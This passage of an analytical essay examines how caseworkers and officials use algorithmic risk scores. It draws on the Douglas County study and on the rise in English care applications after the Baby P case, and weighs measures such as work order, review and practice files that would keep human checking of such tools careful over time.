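Eiermann and colleagues came much closer to observing what staff do with a score. In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports to investigate. During a trial, the county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be placed outside the home within two years. The researchers transcribed recordings of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, some with scores and some without.

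The teams with access went through the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a view before looking at the score. Discussing a report took about 12 minutes on average.

Scores changed only two decisions, both towards intervention. In one, a team was about to drop an unclear allegation of physical abuse when it saw a score of 16. In the other, a team had decided not to open a new case on alleged sexual abuse because the child already had one. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling the existing case.

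Caseworkers never questioned a score that matched their own judgment. They found scores in the middle of the scale useless, and one said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away. Some of their explanations were sound, such as that the tool did not use the new report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured. Others were wrong. For example, they assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records.

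The caseworkers combined the tool with their own judgment, as most of the officials Snow interviewed said they did. But they looked for faults only in scores they disagreed with, so they could easily miss a case where they and the tool were both wrong. The study shows that caseworkers rarely changed their minds, but it did not establish which decisions were right or show that the caseworkers were diligent.

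Eiermann and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the scores and the decisions (p = 0.72), but the estimate is imprecise. For a score ten points higher, the 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 60% in the odds of an investigation to an increase of about 80%.

These results do not refute Wu's, because one county may differ from the rest. Forming a view before seeing the score may itself make caseworkers less likely to defer to it, and these caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. The county had only recently introduced the tool, so staff may have come to rely on it more later.

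### Care applications after the Baby P case

Records of scandals that did not involve algorithms cover much longer periods. Peter Connelly, a toddler known in the press as Baby P, died in 2007 while social workers in the London borough of Haringey were monitoring his family. The national media first reported the case on 11 November 2008, according to the research organisation NFER.

If an English council believes a child is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm at home, it can ask a family court for a care order, which gives the council parental responsibility. Cafcass, the agency that represents children in these cases, counts the applications, and *Three weeks in November... three years on* (Guy, Blessington and Green, 2012) gives the annual totals.

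| Year | Care applications | Change since 2007–08 | Applications per 10,000 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 6,323 | – | 5.8 |
| 2008–09 | 6,488 | +2.6% | 5.9 |
| 2009–10 | 8,832 | +39.7% | 8.0 |
| 2010–11 | 9,204 | +45.6% | 8.3 |
| 2011–12 | 10,218 | +61.6% | 9.2 |

Councils reacted quickly, making 592 care applications in November 2008 and 716 in December, according to The Independent's *Sharp rise in care applications after death of Baby P*. In June 2009 they made 784, more than double the 368 of June 2008, according to The Independent's *Children in care numbers soar*.

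That comparison exaggerates the effect, because applications had been unusually low in mid-2008. New court rules on preparing cases had come into force that April, and some councils may still have been adapting to them. Annual applications rose by about 40% from 2007–08 to 2009–10.

Care applications did not fall back as the news coverage faded. Local Government Lawyer's *Care applications up 70% since Baby P but major variations among councils* later reported a rate of 9.7 applications per 10,000 children. Gibbs's *The rising demand of care applications* reports that Cafcass received 1,092 applications in December 2015, 17% more than a year earlier and about twice the monthly average for 2007–08.

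The scandal probably caused much of the first jump, but it is unlikely to explain seven years of growth by itself. Community Care reported that councils in some areas were receiving 40% more child protection referrals by the end of 2008. Social workers therefore had more cases to consider, although the scandal may have prompted some of those referrals. Councils also reacted differently to the same national news, and 14 of the 152 had a lower application rate in 2011–12 than in 2007–08.

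### Better decisions or more defensive ones

Guy and colleagues tried to find out whether the extra applications were justified. They surveyed children's guardians, the experienced social workers whom Cafcass appoints to represent a child in court independently of the council. One survey covered applications from the three weeks after the story broke, and the other covered the same weeks in 2011.

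| Guardians' view of the application | November 2008 | November 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| At the right time | 53.7% | 67.1% |
| Too late | 43.9% | 28.8% |
| Council should have tried something else first | 10.3% | 14.6% |

Few guardians considered the applications unnecessary or too early, even those made at the height of the coverage. Guardians would probably have said this of many applications if social workers had simply been protecting themselves. Guy and colleagues conclude that the scandal made councils act on families who had already met the legal threshold, including some the councils had known for years.

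But the surveys provide weak evidence that decisions became more accurate. Both cover applications made after the story broke, so neither provides a baseline from before the scandal. Only 55 of the 269 guardians approached answered the first survey, while 203 of 246 answered the second. The share of late applications may also have fallen simply because councils had dealt with their backlog of neglected cases by then.

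The guardians' own standards may also have changed. In the second survey, 48% of the answers about why applications were still rising mentioned Baby P. A guardian who had become more worried about neglect would be more likely to approve of an early application. Guardians also saw only the families that councils took to court, so they could not say how many children in danger the councils had missed.

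Another apparent improvement is partly due to a change in the wording of a survey question. The share of children with more than five years of previous contact with social services fell from 36% to 9%. But the first survey asked how long social services had known the child, and the second asked how long they had continuously provided services. A family that received help in several separate periods would have a longer history by the first measure.

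Some social workers also seemed to be acting defensively. Cafcass said in 2009 that some were passing on "lower level concerns" because they feared under-reacting. Even a constant error rate would affect more families as the number of applications rose. If 4% were premature, the increase from 6,323 to 10,218 applications a year would raise the number of premature ones from about 250 to about 410.

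The simplest explanation is that social workers started going to court at a lower level of concern. This could have improved their decisions overall if they had previously waited too long, as the guardians' answers suggest. It does not mean they became better at telling dangerous homes from safe ones. Similarly, officials who become more sceptical of a decision tool do not necessarily become better at telling its good advice from its bad advice.

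### What would make more careful checking last

An agency can lose what it learned from a scandal if the staff who experienced it become less careful or leave. Suppose a scandal raises the share of wrong advice that officials override from 30% to 50%. If 15% of staff leave each year and their replacements override 30%, after five years 44% of the original staff remain and the average falls to 39%. If those who stay also lose a tenth of their remaining improvement each year, the average falls to 35%. Training that brought every recruit to 50% would prevent the loss from turnover.

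The evidence on turnover is indirect. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that risk assessment tools lead inexperienced caseworkers to believe they are acting objectively, even though the information they enter may be biased. It also cites research suggesting that such tools have worsened turnover, because caseworkers leave in frustration at how adversarial the assessments make their work. A tool could therefore drive away some of the people best able to question it. But this evidence does not show whether checking declines as staff leave.

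Rules have been tested more directly. Kentucky's 2011 law left the final decision to judges, and its effect faded. Between 2013 and 2017, the state introduced a stricter rule that automatically released people arrested for certain minor offences if their risk score was low (Albright 2025). Judges could not return to their old habits in these cases because they no longer decided them. But such a rule also removes the official who might notice that a score is wrong.

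A rule about the order of work could preserve that judgment. In Douglas County, Colorado, caseworkers had to discuss a report before opening the score. A benefits agency could require staff to record what the payslips show before seeing the tool's flag. New recruits would follow the same procedure even if they had never heard of the scandal. The study there shows that staff can work this way, but it did not compare this order with the reverse, so it cannot show whether the procedure improves checking.

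Green proposes a safeguard that relies less on individual officials. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that staff can oversee it effectively, and the justification would have to pass a public review. The burden of proof would stay with the agency even as its staff changed. But a single review before adoption would not show whether staff checked less carefully five years later, so the agency would need to measure their oversight again.

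Skitka found that reminders to verify did not help and that training about automation bias helped only partly, but the experiment did not follow the students for months or years. The guardians' answers show that a scandal can stay in professionals' minds for at least three years, but the guardians dealt with endangered children every day. An official who processes routine rent benefit applications might have less reason to think about an old scandal.

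Experience with a reliable tool could make officials less careful, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect. Suppose an official who checks a file properly notices 80% of the tool's mistakes. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, the official finds one mistake in every 12.5 files on average. If it is wrong in only 1%, finding one takes 125 files. At ten minutes per file, each mistake found then takes about 21 hours of checking instead of two, and a busy official might reasonably stop checking.

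The long-term records are a poor test of this prediction. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed their tools less over time, but those tools predicted future behaviour, and a judge rarely learns whether a particular prediction was right. Benefits officials who can compare a flag with a payslip get much clearer feedback, so they might come to trust a good tool more quickly.

An agency could make checking more rewarding by adding practice files with known mistakes and correcting any wrong decisions before they affected anyone. If it added four such files to every 100 handled with the more accurate tool, officials would find about one mistake in every 26 files instead of one in every 125. It would also need practice files with correct advice, so that officials who rejected everything did not appear careful. Repeating the exercise every year would show whether checking improved after a scandal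 and how long the improvement lasted.
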